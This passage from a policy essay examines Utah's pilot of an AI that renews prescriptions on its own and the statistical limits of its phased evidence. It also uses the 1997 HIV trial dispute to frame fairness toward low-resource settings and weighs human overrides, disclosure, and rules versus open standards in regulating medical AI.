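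An autonomy safety case goes with this record. Like the safety cases for driverless cars, it has to show that the system is safe enough to act alone within the stated limits. In the example, the hospital would have to explain how the AI checks that the patient had a kidney test. If the AI relies on the patient's word, the hospital would have to disclose that weakness, and a reviewer could object to it.

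If a pilot has an expiry date, people who want to continue it have to argue for doing so. Otherwise, it can become permanent because nobody gets round to reviewing it.

Utah's contract with Doctronic has many of these features. The parties signed it in October 2025, although the published version is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The office can suspend some state rules so that a company can test a product. The table compares the agreement with what a permission record should include.

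| Part of the record | Utah's agreement with Doctronic |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Renewing verified prescriptions for Utah residents, for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of 192 drugs |
| Forbidden actions | Starting a new drug, changing a treatment, renewing a controlled substance |
| Who is answerable | The company, for monitoring, operating and maintaining the system |
| Evidence for moving to the next stage | Several measures, such as agreement with physicians, but no pass marks |
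| Withdrawal | Either the Office or the company may end the agreement at any time, for any reason |
| Expiry | 12 months after signature, with one possible extension of up to 12 months |

The most serious gap is that the measures have no pass marks. One measure is how often the AI and physicians agree, but no one specified whether 90% would be enough. Another is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves without modification, which a system could raise just by being more permissive.

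The agreement is also weak on individual responsibility. A clinician can be named on the prescription as its prescriber, but state regulators agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being named. Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and exempt renewals under the pilot from the cap.

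### How the pilot works

Doctronic launched the service in January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the price as $4 per renewal. Under the agreement, a patient first proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any blood tests that were due. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends renewal. Otherwise it passes the request to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

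The list of 192 drugs includes vitamins, allergy tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, non-insulin diabetes treatments and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances. The Office says it also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, though the last exclusion is disputable.

The entry test was weak. Doctronic's proposal relied on the company's own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made the same complaint about several recent medical AI tools, whose public validation rested on simulations, company-authored preprints and internal comparisons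 in settings unlike those where they are used. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello also objected that there was little information on how well Doctronic's system performed and no plan for an independent evaluation.

After launch, the agreement provides for three phases.

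| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Autonomous deployment begins with Phase Two, when renewals first reach pharmacies without a physician's approval. This is the step from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's ladder.

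Accounts differ on whether the threshold of 250 applies to the whole pilot or to each drug class. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, a law firm's article, describes physician review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class, and Nonalgorithmic gives a similar account. But the signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and does not mention drug classes. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in *JAMA Health Forum*, also gives a total of 250 patients. The Office can amend the protocol in writing, so a later change might explain the per-class figure.

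Doctronic's list sorts the drugs into nine groups, so a threshold of 250 cases per group would mean 2,250 cases under full review before the last group could move to the next stage.

The pilot's current phase is also unclear. State officials placed it in Phase One in April, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which covers results published in May, also places it there. Nonalgorithmic's account from November describes the phases but doesn't identify the current one. By the end of September the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals. That could be enough if the threshold is 250 patients overall, but if it is 250 per group, at most two of the nine groups could have passed. The original 12 months ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open in November, so the Office presumably granted an extension.

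### Early results

In Utah's first data release, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. Doctronic says its AI agreed with human doctors 97% of the time and that there were no adverse events. Fierce Healthcare points out that the early data came from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. It adds that the system was generally overcautious, "which is good", and that most disagreements involved mild risks. Overcaution protects patients if a physician is free to take the escalated cases, but it also leaves more than a quarter of the work with physicians.

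In Phase One, a high rate of agreement between reviewers and the AI can make the system look safer than it is. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it. If the AI never obtained a recent blood test, a physician who reads only what the AI collected won't see the result either, so they can agree and both be wrong.

The rate also depends on how evaluators count agreement. Suppose two physicians independently review each renewal, and each objects to 10% of them. A company could truthfully report 99% agreement if it counts cases where at least one physician agrees with the AI, or 81% if it counts only cases where both do.

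Nonalgorithmic cites later figures that journalists obtained from the state and that the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals under review, there were safety concerns and both physicians disagreed with the AI. If these 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of them. The count excludes cases in which only one physician objected.

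Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26%, far below the 72% in the first data. The two percentages are probably shares of different totals, since many requests may end before the AI makes a recommendation, for example because the drug is not on the list. Either way, the service had helped far fewer people than it had received requests. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

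### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter that strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and they wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal beforehand. They argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects or new drug interactions, and that without this assessment, patients might stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

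The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly wrote to the Board's chair that a refill request may be when a doctor discovers that a disease is getting worse. The College acknowledged that physicians were reviewing the AI's decisions in the current phase, but it was concerned about any plan to let AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

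These objections call for different responses. More consultation and stronger evidence might satisfy the Board, which asked for a suspension while discussions took place. The College's position rules out Phases Two and Three by definition, so no result from Phase One could satisfy it. Many prescribers seem to share the College's view, since fewer than a quarter in LaRocco and colleagues' survey supported autonomous refills even of low-risk drugs.

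State officials replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. They argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) that the service already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal before it went out. They said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that patients would still have to see a physician regularly, and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the Board to review the data with them, and told its members that such a letter should have come out of a public meeting.

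This answers the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it does little to address the worry about what comes next, because the safeguard it relies on disappears in Phase Two. The officials wrote that "consistent safety" in Phase One would be a condition for going further, but without pass marks the Board could not know what results they would accept.

The Board's fear about outdated treatment is even harder to test in a short pilot, because someone who spends two years on a drug that no longer suits them may never have an event that anyone would report. The safeguard is a limit on how many renewals a patient can have between visits. Under the agreement, that limit depends on the accepted standard of care for each drug.

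The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes a progress report from about three months after launch. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office judged that its safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had put off most of those measurements until later phases. Delaying them is reasonable for safety, but it means officials could widen the pilot before they know whether it helps patients take their medicine.

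### The May memorandum

Critics had also pointed out that the AI did not have patients' full medical records. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to make access to those records a condition of the pilot and compared three options.

- **Option A** would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's health record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
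- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend one or the other, and to record the reason if the patient declined.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot as it was.

The Office chose Option B. Its main argument is that requiring full records would hold the AI to a standard that several existing services don't meet. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, while a full record would add laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits. But many renewals already happen without that information. In Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. In ordinary primary care, a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little review of each one.

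This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor. The Office then concedes that the comparison is incomplete. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them, but neither is true of an exchange of text messages. The pilot treats chronic disease, where records matter most because the right dose can depend on how a patient's kidney function or blood pressure has changed over time.

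Despite this concession, the Office argues for Option B on the grounds that the most sensitive drugs are already off the list, so a compulsory record would add little. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memorandum itself gives as an example of a medicine for which kidney results are relevant. Nonalgorithmic notes that levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan, which are also on the list, need blood tests for safe use, and quotes researchers who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see".

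The Office's own new conditions also undercut the claim that the list had already dealt with the problem. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and similar medicines. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it wanted the AI to ask about bleeding and other warning signs before each refill and to send any positive answer to a physician. Patients would also need a physician visit at about 90 days, further physician reviews twice a year, and current laboratory values on file before release. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. For these drugs, the Office in effect demanded information that it had decided only to encourage for the pilot as a whole. That may well be the right policy, since it makes the requirement depend on the drug's risk.

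The memorandum also overstates how much Option A would reduce access. The Office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access. But under Option A, they could still get a renewal by accepting the free appointment. Only patients who declined it or couldn't get one soon enough would be shut out, and nobody knows how many there are. Option B would at least help to find out, because Doctronic would have to record why patients declined.

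The Office also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals would prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects or cost, or because they feel well. The estimate is a good reason to run the pilot, but it can't be used to decide how much harm the AI should be allowed to do. Another of the Office's reassurances is that a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but this is true only in Phase One. In Phase Two, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy.

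### What 250 cases can prove

If the first 250 renewals pass without a serious event, the results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate from zero to about 1.2%. If each renewal independently has a probability *p* of causing a serious event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would cause about 1,200 serious events.

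| Cases without a serious event | Highest rate still compatible with the results | How Utah might reach this number |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10% | One drug group's share of 250, if the nine groups were equal |
| 250 | 1.2% | Phase One, as the agreement defines it |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Phases One and Two together |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 250 in each of the nine groups |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | |

It matters whether the threshold applies to each drug group, because 250 patients in all would average little more than one for each of the 192 drugs. Hundreds of uneventful renewals of allergy tablets would provide almost no evidence about the safety of renewing apixaban.

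A run of 250 cases is much better at exposing common faults. If the AI made a recognisable error in 2% of requests, the chance of seeing none in 250 cases would be less than 1%. Phase One is therefore a sensible way to find out whether the software misreads labels or fails to ask about pregnancy, but officials can't use it to show that serious harm is rare.

The calculation also favors the pilot because it assumes that someone would hear about a serious event. The agreement requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes of which it "becomes aware", and a patient who has a bleed two months later may go to a hospital where no one has heard of the company. Telephoning every patient, or matching renewals to hospital admissions, would make an absence of reports much more informative.

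Because a physician approves each renewal in Phase One, a run without problems is also weak evidence of how the AI would do alone. The cases in which the physician overruled the AI are more useful, because they show what the AI would have done without review. The 1,000 cases in Phase Two are the first direct test of the AI's own decisions, because those decisions reach patients.

Sampling in Phase Three would find rare errors slowly. Suppose the service handles 1,000 renewals a month and two of them are dangerously wrong. Physicians who review a random 5% would find one about every ten months, and those who review 10% would find one about every five. They could find dangerous errors sooner by checking every renewal for blood thinners and only a few for vitamins, but the agreement does not require this.

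### Narrowing the pilot while widening the programme

Utah has already taken back a little of what it granted. According to the slides for the Board, the state has removed one drug from the list, clarified the process for certain others, and strengthened Doctronic's requirements on health records and continuity of care. It has also updated the terms on liability and plans to check the company's data independently. Critics had asked for several of these changes, so the dispute improved the pilot even though the Board did not get the suspension it sought. But the changes followed letters and press coverage, which a less controversial product might not attract, rather than any trigger the parties had agreed in advance.

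Meanwhile, the state has extended the approach to other services. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots have outside evaluators. Doctronic's pilot had none at launch. One of the new pilots allows an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case (*Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, KLIF, 2026). A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal, so it makes sense to start again from full review rather than rely on Doctronic's results.

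State permission also has limits, because the state can waive only its own rules. The agreement requires Doctronic to obtain any federal approvals it needs, but the company's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration.

The Office has asked the Board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals. If all of them went ahead on Doctronic's terms, officials would receive 480 monthly reports a year. They would have to read the reports closely enough to notice when a system should lose some of its autonomy, and like a hospital's reviewers, they could review only a limited number.

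## The fairness objection: weaker protection for people with fewer choices

Utah officials defended the Doctronic pilot partly by pointing out that many patients already renew prescriptions with little review. Officials could make the same argument anywhere care is poor, and it would justify looser standards where care is worse. Critics consider this unfair because the people with the worst services would get the weakest protection.

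In the rural district from the earlier example, 10% of the people who see no clinician come to harm, so officials might let an AI system that harmed 6% of its patients act alone there. They would refuse to let the same system replace the city's clinicians, who harm only 3% of their patients. The district would get a system that the city considers too dangerous for most of its own residents. The district would also have nobody to review the system's decisions, and probably less evidence about how well the system works there.

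The district's patients would also bear the risk while the developer learned. Suppose the developer uses the first 100,000 cases there to find faults, then sells the city a corrected version that harms only 3% of patients. The early version harms 6,000 people in the district, 3,000 more than the corrected one would have. With no care at all, 10,000 would have come to harm, so the district is still better off, but the city benefits from the corrections without exposing its own patients to the early version.

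The arrangement may also become permanent, since a ministry that has the software has less reason to hire doctors. Political choices also partly caused the shortage. In *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI*, a 2025 critique of optimism about AI in global health, McCoy and colleagues point out that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which now promote AI, once backed policies that weakened public health systems. Some loans required health ministries to charge patients fees, which kept many poor people away. If people lack care because institutions failed them, a standard that treats the lack of care as a reason for less protection reduces the consequences of that failure for those institutions.

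### The 1997 dispute over HIV trials

Medical researchers had a similar argument in 1997 about trials of drugs to stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. Earlier research had shown that zidovudine (AZT) greatly reduced transmission, and American doctors recommended it for all pregnant women with HIV. But a course cost about $800, according to The New York Review of Books, far more than poorer countries could afford, so researchers tested cheaper treatments there. In all but one of the trials, women in the control group received a placebo.

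Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen condemned the trials as unethical in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Angell agreed in an editorial in the same issue, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*. At the time, the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, promised the "best proven" treatment to every patient in a study, including those in the control group. The trials' sponsors had instead applied the local standard, which was no treatment. Angell compared their reasoning with the defence of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed 412 poor Black men with syphilis for decades and left them untreated even after penicillin became widely available. Defenders of that study had also said that the men probably wouldn't have been treated anyway. Angell feared that accepting a local standard would let researchers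 do things to poor people abroad that they could not do at home.

The directors of the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the trials' main American sponsors, replied that women at the study sites would otherwise get no preventive drug, and that a placebo group would show most quickly and reliably whether the cheaper treatment was better than no drug. The World Health Organization had made a similar point when it called for the studies (Bayer 2016). A comparison with the full American treatment would have needed more women and more time, and would have shown only how the cheaper treatment compared with one that the host countries couldn't afford.

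The trials showed that a short course of AZT worked significantly better than a placebo. This supports the sponsors' claim that the research would be useful to poorer countries, but it doesn't show that the sponsors treated the control groups fairly.

Later guidelines disagree about which standard applies. In 2000, the World Medical Association revised the Declaration to require researchers to test new treatments against the best current proven treatment, where one existed. *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research* (2005) says that other bodies, including Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, rejected an absolute rule. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission took a middle position in *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of International Clinical Trials*. It said researchers should normally give the control group an established effective treatment,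 whether or not the host country has it. Those who want to give less must justify it to an ethics committee, and people from the host country, including patients, should have a strong voice. In its *Letter Regarding Challenges Conducting Research in Developing Countries*, Public Citizen complained that the Commission had fallen back on procedure and avoided the hard decisions.

The dispute was still going on almost twenty years later. In *Researchers’ First Duty Is to the Participants*, Srinivasan, Loff and colleagues (2016) objected to a trial of cervical cancer screening in Mumbai that ran from 1997 to 2015. One group of women received no screening, and the researchers counted how many in each group died of the disease.

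### How far the comparison holds

The closest parallel to AI is a drug trial that the National Bioethics Advisory Commission discussed. In 2001, an American company proposed to test a new drug on premature babies in Latin America who had a potentially fatal breathing disorder. Some of the babies would receive a placebo, although an approved drug could save their lives. In a similar study in Europe, every baby would receive a drug. The company argued that the Latin American babies would be no worse off, because their hospitals didn't have the approved drug. The Commission replied that a lack of available care could not be the main justification, especially when the benefits would go mostly to richer countries. The same reply would apply to an AI company that ran an unsupervised system in a poor country to collect evidence that would help sell it in rich ones, particularly if the company could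 afford reviewers.

The comparison with the HIV trials is weaker when a health ministry buys software for its own people. Critics of the trials objected that researchers withheld an effective drug from the placebo group. When a ministry installs X-ray software, the patients comparable to that group are those in districts without it. If the software is known to save lives, Angell's principle becomes an argument against withholding it from them.

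The better option is also harder to supply here than it was in the AZT trials. The sponsors could have bought the drug for a few hundred women and shipped it to the clinics. A ministry cannot supply radiologists to every district, although it may be able to pay for some remote review.

Doctors also knew that AZT worked, while the evidence on whether human reviewers improve an AI's decisions is mixed. In the same editorial, Angell discussed a trial in Uganda that had given some people with HIV a placebo instead of drugs to prevent tuberculosis. Angell thought the placebo was justifiable only if there had been real doubt about whether the drugs worked, regardless of what treatment patients in Uganda usually got. By that test, letting an AI act without a reviewer is a serious wrong where reviewers are known to prevent harm, and a much smaller one where nobody knows whether they help.

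A trial has an ethics committee and an end date, and its participants are supposed to give informed consent. AI deployment is more worrying because a clinic can use the software without any of these.

*Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* also distinguishes two meanings of "local standard": the care that people actually receive and the care that experts in the region agree they should receive. Suppose a country's guidelines require a clinician to examine every child with suspected pneumonia, but a remote clinic has no clinician. Officials can compare the AI with the care children now get to decide whether it would help this year, and use the guideline to decide what they still owe those children after installing it. The unfairness comes from using the care children now get to decide what they are still owed.

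### A human override in every setting

Brown and Yamoah's *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (August 2026) proposes requirements that would apply no matter how few doctors a place has. It covers systems in sub-Saharan Africa whose diagnoses or triage decisions lead to action without mandatory human review. It discusses tuberculosis software in Tanzania, eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia, and chatbots in Ghana that assess symptoms by mobile phone. Some people in Ghana may rely mainly on a chatbot to decide whether to see anyone in person.

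They argue that patients in all three countries are not told that software made the assessment and have no formal way to ask a person to check it. They relied on published studies and policy documents and did not interview patients or audit clinics, so their evidence is stronger that no one is required to tell patients than that no one tells them. As of 2024, seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had put formal AI regulation into effect.

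Brown and Yamoah want patients to be told about the system in their own language and given an explanation they can understand. They also want every system to have a human override, so that no output is beyond review. Hospitals and ministries would check for the override before buying, and a system without one would fail "regardless of the system's technical performance". A developer also could not justify a missing override by pointing to a shortage of doctors.

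The form of the override matters. At one point they suggest making human review mandatory, which would end autonomous deployment. Their detailed proposal would instead let a patient or clinician ask for review before the output takes effect. The system could then act alone in most cases, and a clinic without a doctor might manage this arrangement.

The paper describes its principles as hypotheses. It leaves to future research whether overrides are feasible in poorly resourced clinics, though much of the proposal's value depends on this.

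### Health systems before AI

McCoy and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can deploy AI successfully or ethically where a health system lacks the people and resources to provide effective care. They use a framework from the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer, who held that good care depends on staff, "stuff" such as drugs and equipment, space, systems and social support. Even perfect sepsis predictions will not save patients in a hospital without antibiotics. More than half of the health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity. A Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease did very well in initial tests but failed in Thailand because of problems with staff training, internet access, clinic lighting and patients' trust.

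They also object that a month of cloud computing in a poor setting might use up money that could have bought essential medicines, so health systems that struggle to find staff should put their workforce first. *Foundation first* (Dahir and Muse, 2026) makes a similar case for Somalia, where the telecommunications industry is dynamic but electricity and primary care are uneven. People with a phone signal can therefore have access to a chatbot but nowhere to go when it tells them to see a doctor.

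This is a strong argument against AI that finds illnesses nobody can treat, but a weaker one where AI supplies the only thing missing. For example, a tuberculosis programme may have drugs, a laboratory and an X-ray truck but no one to read the films. Training a reader might still be the better investment, but showing that would require comparing costs and results, which McCoy and colleagues do not do.

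They say they are not calling for a halt to AI and that there is "no single, universal threshold for readiness", because readiness depends on the health system and the technology. So they too favour a context-sensitive standard, but scarcity makes theirs stricter. They also write that AI should enter strategic discussions only when a health system has sustainable capabilities in all five of Farmer's areas. Few of the places with the greatest shortages could meet that condition soon.

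### What a uniform requirement can cost

Strict requirements can exclude the clinics that would benefit most from AI. Changaris and Niameh (2026), in *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, raise this concern about American clinics that serve rural patients and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. These clinics often lack the data and specialist staff for continuous monitoring, so uniform technical and reporting standards could mean that only well-funded hospitals can use AI. The paper is discussing AI whose outputs a clinician reviews. The problem is worse if the rules require a clinician and the clinic has none.

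Suppose a ministry has $300,000 for a region where 300,000 people would otherwise get no care, and 10% of people without care come to harm. An AI system costs $1 per patient, and 6% of its patients come to harm. Remote review and other safeguards would cut this rate to 4% but raise the cost to $3 per patient. Without the safeguards, the AI reaches everyone and 18,000 people come to harm. With them, it reaches only 100,000 people. Of these, 4,000 come to harm, as do 20,000 of the 200,000 left without care, for a total of 24,000. On this budget, the safeguards would reduce total harm only if they added less than 50 cents per patient.

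Critics can reply that the small budget is the injustice and that the ministry or its donors should pay for both coverage and safeguards. That may be true, but the regulator who writes the safety rule usually doesn't control the budget. If the regulator writes a rule that depends on money that never arrives, patients are harmed.

People in the region may also want the system. Someone with a persistent cough who lives two days from a hospital could reasonably prefer software that misses one case in ten to having no test. Denying them the software because people in the city get something better would make them worse off without giving them a doctor. Their preference is good evidence that the software would help, but it can't show that the ministry has done enough, because the ministry decided which options to offer.

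### Fixing the minimum and varying the autonomy

A middle position lets the level of autonomy vary but requires certain protections everywhere. Changaris and Niameh would keep clinician review, transparency and awareness of bias as core protections, while giving poorer clinics simpler paperwork, more time to introduce audits, or shared resources. *Governing Generative AI for Healthy Ageing* (2026) would limit low-resource settings to the two lowest tiers of AI output. These settings would still need basic verification, a simple log and periodic human review, but a senior clinician, rather than a specialist team, could supervise the system.

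Both proposals assume that a clinician is available. If the minimum requires a clinician to review every case, a place without clinicians gets no AI, and the middle position has the same effect as the uniform rule it was meant to soften. Brown and Yamoah avoid this problem if their override requires a clinician to review cases only on request.

A fairer way to set the minimum is to ask which protections the shortage prevents. A lack of doctors can justify less review by doctors, and it may justify a higher error rate if the alternative is worse. It cannot justify keeping patients uninformed, because a health worker can explain in a minute that a computer read the X-ray. It also cannot justify leaving injured patients without help if the developer or the ministry could pay for it. Officials who drop these protections are using patients' poor alternatives as an excuse to save money or effort.

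### Whether the safeguards work without staff

**Override** is the hardest to provide, but clinics may be able to build on existing habits. *Algorithmic ethics and healthcare pluralism* (Maccaro, 2026) draws on four field studies in Benin, where nurses and technicians often consult senior colleagues through WhatsApp groups. A ministry could pay some of those colleagues to answer requests for review within a set time. Without payment and a deadline, the override would depend on whether someone happened to reply. Benin's hospitals also have frequent power cuts, so the clinic needs a rule for when nobody can be reached.

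A right to ask for review also does little for the patients who most need it, those wrongly cleared, because people seldom dispute good news. Suppose tuberculosis software wrongly clears 20 people, and 5% of everyone it clears asks for a second opinion. If people with the disease are no more likely to ask than others, only about one of the 20 will get a second opinion.

The clinic could instead let a health worker overrule the software in one direction. The worker could send anyone with a lasting cough for a laboratory test, even if the software had cleared them, but could not cancel a referral. This requires no skill in reading X-rays and no internet connection, so a clinic without a doctor could offer it immediately. It is only a partial substitute for a radiologist, because it uses up laboratory tests and would miss infected people who have no symptoms.

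**Disclosure** is much easier. Brown and Yamoah prefer a spoken notice, a simple sign on a phone screen or a standard statement in the local language to a long consent form. A useful notice would say that no doctor has looked at the X-ray, that the software sometimes misses tuberculosis, and that the patient should return if the cough continues. Telling patients to return also improves safety, because a sick person is then less likely to stay home after a falsely reassuring result. However, Brown and Yamoah also want patients told that they have a right to human review. That statement is false if no reviewer exists, so the override has to be in place first.

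Redress requires a record of what the system did, somewhere to complain and someone able to pay. A lawsuit in a distant city is of little use to most rural patients. A ministry could write something simpler into the purchase contract, such as free treatment for anyone the system harmed and a compensation fund financed by the developer. A charge of 10 cents on each of 500,000 scans would raise $50,000, enough to pay 20 people $2,500 each. The fund would also have to pay for tracing some of the patients whom the software cleared, because many of the people harmed would not know to file a claim.

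Full record-keeping may be too expensive. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* acknowledges that poorer countries might not be able to afford the infrastructure for its liability framework without outside funding. A log of the software version, the score and the action taken would cost far less, and would usually show whether the system had cleared a particular patient.

**Local consent** is possible even where there are no doctors. *Microbicides Development Programme* (2009) describes how researchers in Mwanza, Tanzania, involved the community in deciding what standard of care participants should receive in a trial of a vaginal gel to prevent HIV. A district considering AI could hold similar discussions, provided residents learn what care city patients get and can refuse the system or withdraw from it later. Local leaders may not speak for people who never reach a clinic, so organisers would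 have to seek those people out.

Health workers who aren't consulted about a system may still refuse to use it. Maccaro found that clinicians in Benin often examined the patient or consulted a colleague instead of using imported digital tools. Nurses assessing children with malaria relied on parents' accounts and recent travel, which the triage apps could not capture well. Maccaro regards this as a considered judgement that the tools didn't suit local needs. Some of those judgements may have been wrong, since the field studies did not establish that the children did better without the apps. But a ministry that consulted the health workers before buying the tools could have chosen or adapted them differently.

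People's consent can make it fair to expose them to a risk, but it does not make the shortage fair, and none of these safeguards would end the shortage. McCoy and colleagues suggest that funders match spending on AI with a proportional investment in the health system. A donor who pays for X-ray software in a district might also pay to train people to read X-rays there. This would raise the price of each project, so fewer districts might get the software. A government could also count training it had already planned as its contribution. Officials could limit the second problem by tying renewal of the software's permission to the number of new staff working in the district.

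## Fixed rules or judgement by context

A ministry that requires the same basic protections everywhere, but lets autonomy vary, must still decide how to word its requirements. It could tell clinics that X-ray software may act alone only if it misses no more than 10% of tuberculosis cases in a local test, or only where that is reasonably safe. Lawyers would call the 10% limit a rule, because officials settle what it demands before anyone acts, and "reasonably safe" a standard, because a judge or inspector works out what it demands in each case. "Standard" has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday use, so "open standard" is a clearer name.

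A rule can still depend on context. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider how many steps an AI agent should take between checks. They propose a formula rather than a simple rule such as "at most ten" or an open standard such as "as many as is reasonable". If each step is right with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were right, then all *L* steps in a run are right with probability at least *p*ᴸ. The longest permitted run is the largest *L* that keeps *p*ᴸ at or above a chosen target. With a target of 50%, an agent with a *p* of 95% can take 13 steps between checks, and one with a *p* of 99% can take 68. If the task is riskier and the target is 90%, the second agent can take only ten. The limit varies with the agent and the task, but anyone with the figures can work it out beforehand.

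The legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when officials decide its content. On this view, a context-sensitive standard can be a detailed rule, and many objections to letting requirements vary by context apply mainly to open standards.

### When a rule costs less

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and open standards by their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because officials have to work out the answers in advance. Open standards usually cost more to use, because people have to work out what the law requires before they act, and a court may have to work it out again afterwards.

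Suppose a rule on X-ray software would cost $2 million to research and write, and clinics could then apply it for $100 per decision. An open standard would cost only $200,000 to write, but clinics would need $4,000 of expert advice for each decision. The rule costs $1.8 million more to create but saves $3,900 per decision, so it becomes cheaper overall at the 462nd decision. Reaching that point would take less than six months in a country with 1,000 such decisions a year, but more than four and a half years in a country with 100.

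*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) uses this argument to favour rules for AI, because AI is becoming a general-purpose technology and the same decisions will come up often. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A clinic without a lawyer can understand a 10% limit. If clinics are told to be "reasonably safe", a cautious one may turn down useful software and a reckless one may take a chance, and neither may learn whether it judged correctly until somebody sues.

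The speed of AI development, by contrast, favours open standards. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that a rule's clarity becomes a liability when technology changes quickly, because rewriting the rule is expensive. If the ministry in the example had to replace its rule every two years and handled 100 decisions a year, each version would cover only 200 decisions, and the open standard would be cheaper. Drafters can reduce this problem by writing rules about things that change slowly. For example, when a new version of one tuberculosis software product raised its typical scores, a rule that fixed the score for referring a patient would have become outdated, but a rule that clinics must recalibrate after every update would still have worked.

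The choice also depends on who holds the evidence. A regulator can compare hundreds of clinics, but a clinic knows more about its own staff, patients and equipment. An open standard can take account of what the clinic knows now, while a rule relies on what officials knew when they wrote it. But the clinic also decides which of its results to show. One solution is to fix how clinics collect evidence and leave more room for judgement about what that evidence justifies. The ministry could specify the test and the number of cases, and require clinics to publish every result, including tests the software failed.

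*From Principles to Rules* (2024), which covers only the most advanced AI systems, recommends that governments begin with broad principles and close supervision, then probably move towards rules. This fits Kaplow's analysis, because only a handful of developers build such systems and officials don't yet know what good rules would be. But the approach depends on regulators having enough skilled staff to supervise developers until rules are in place.

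### What deployers can do with discretion

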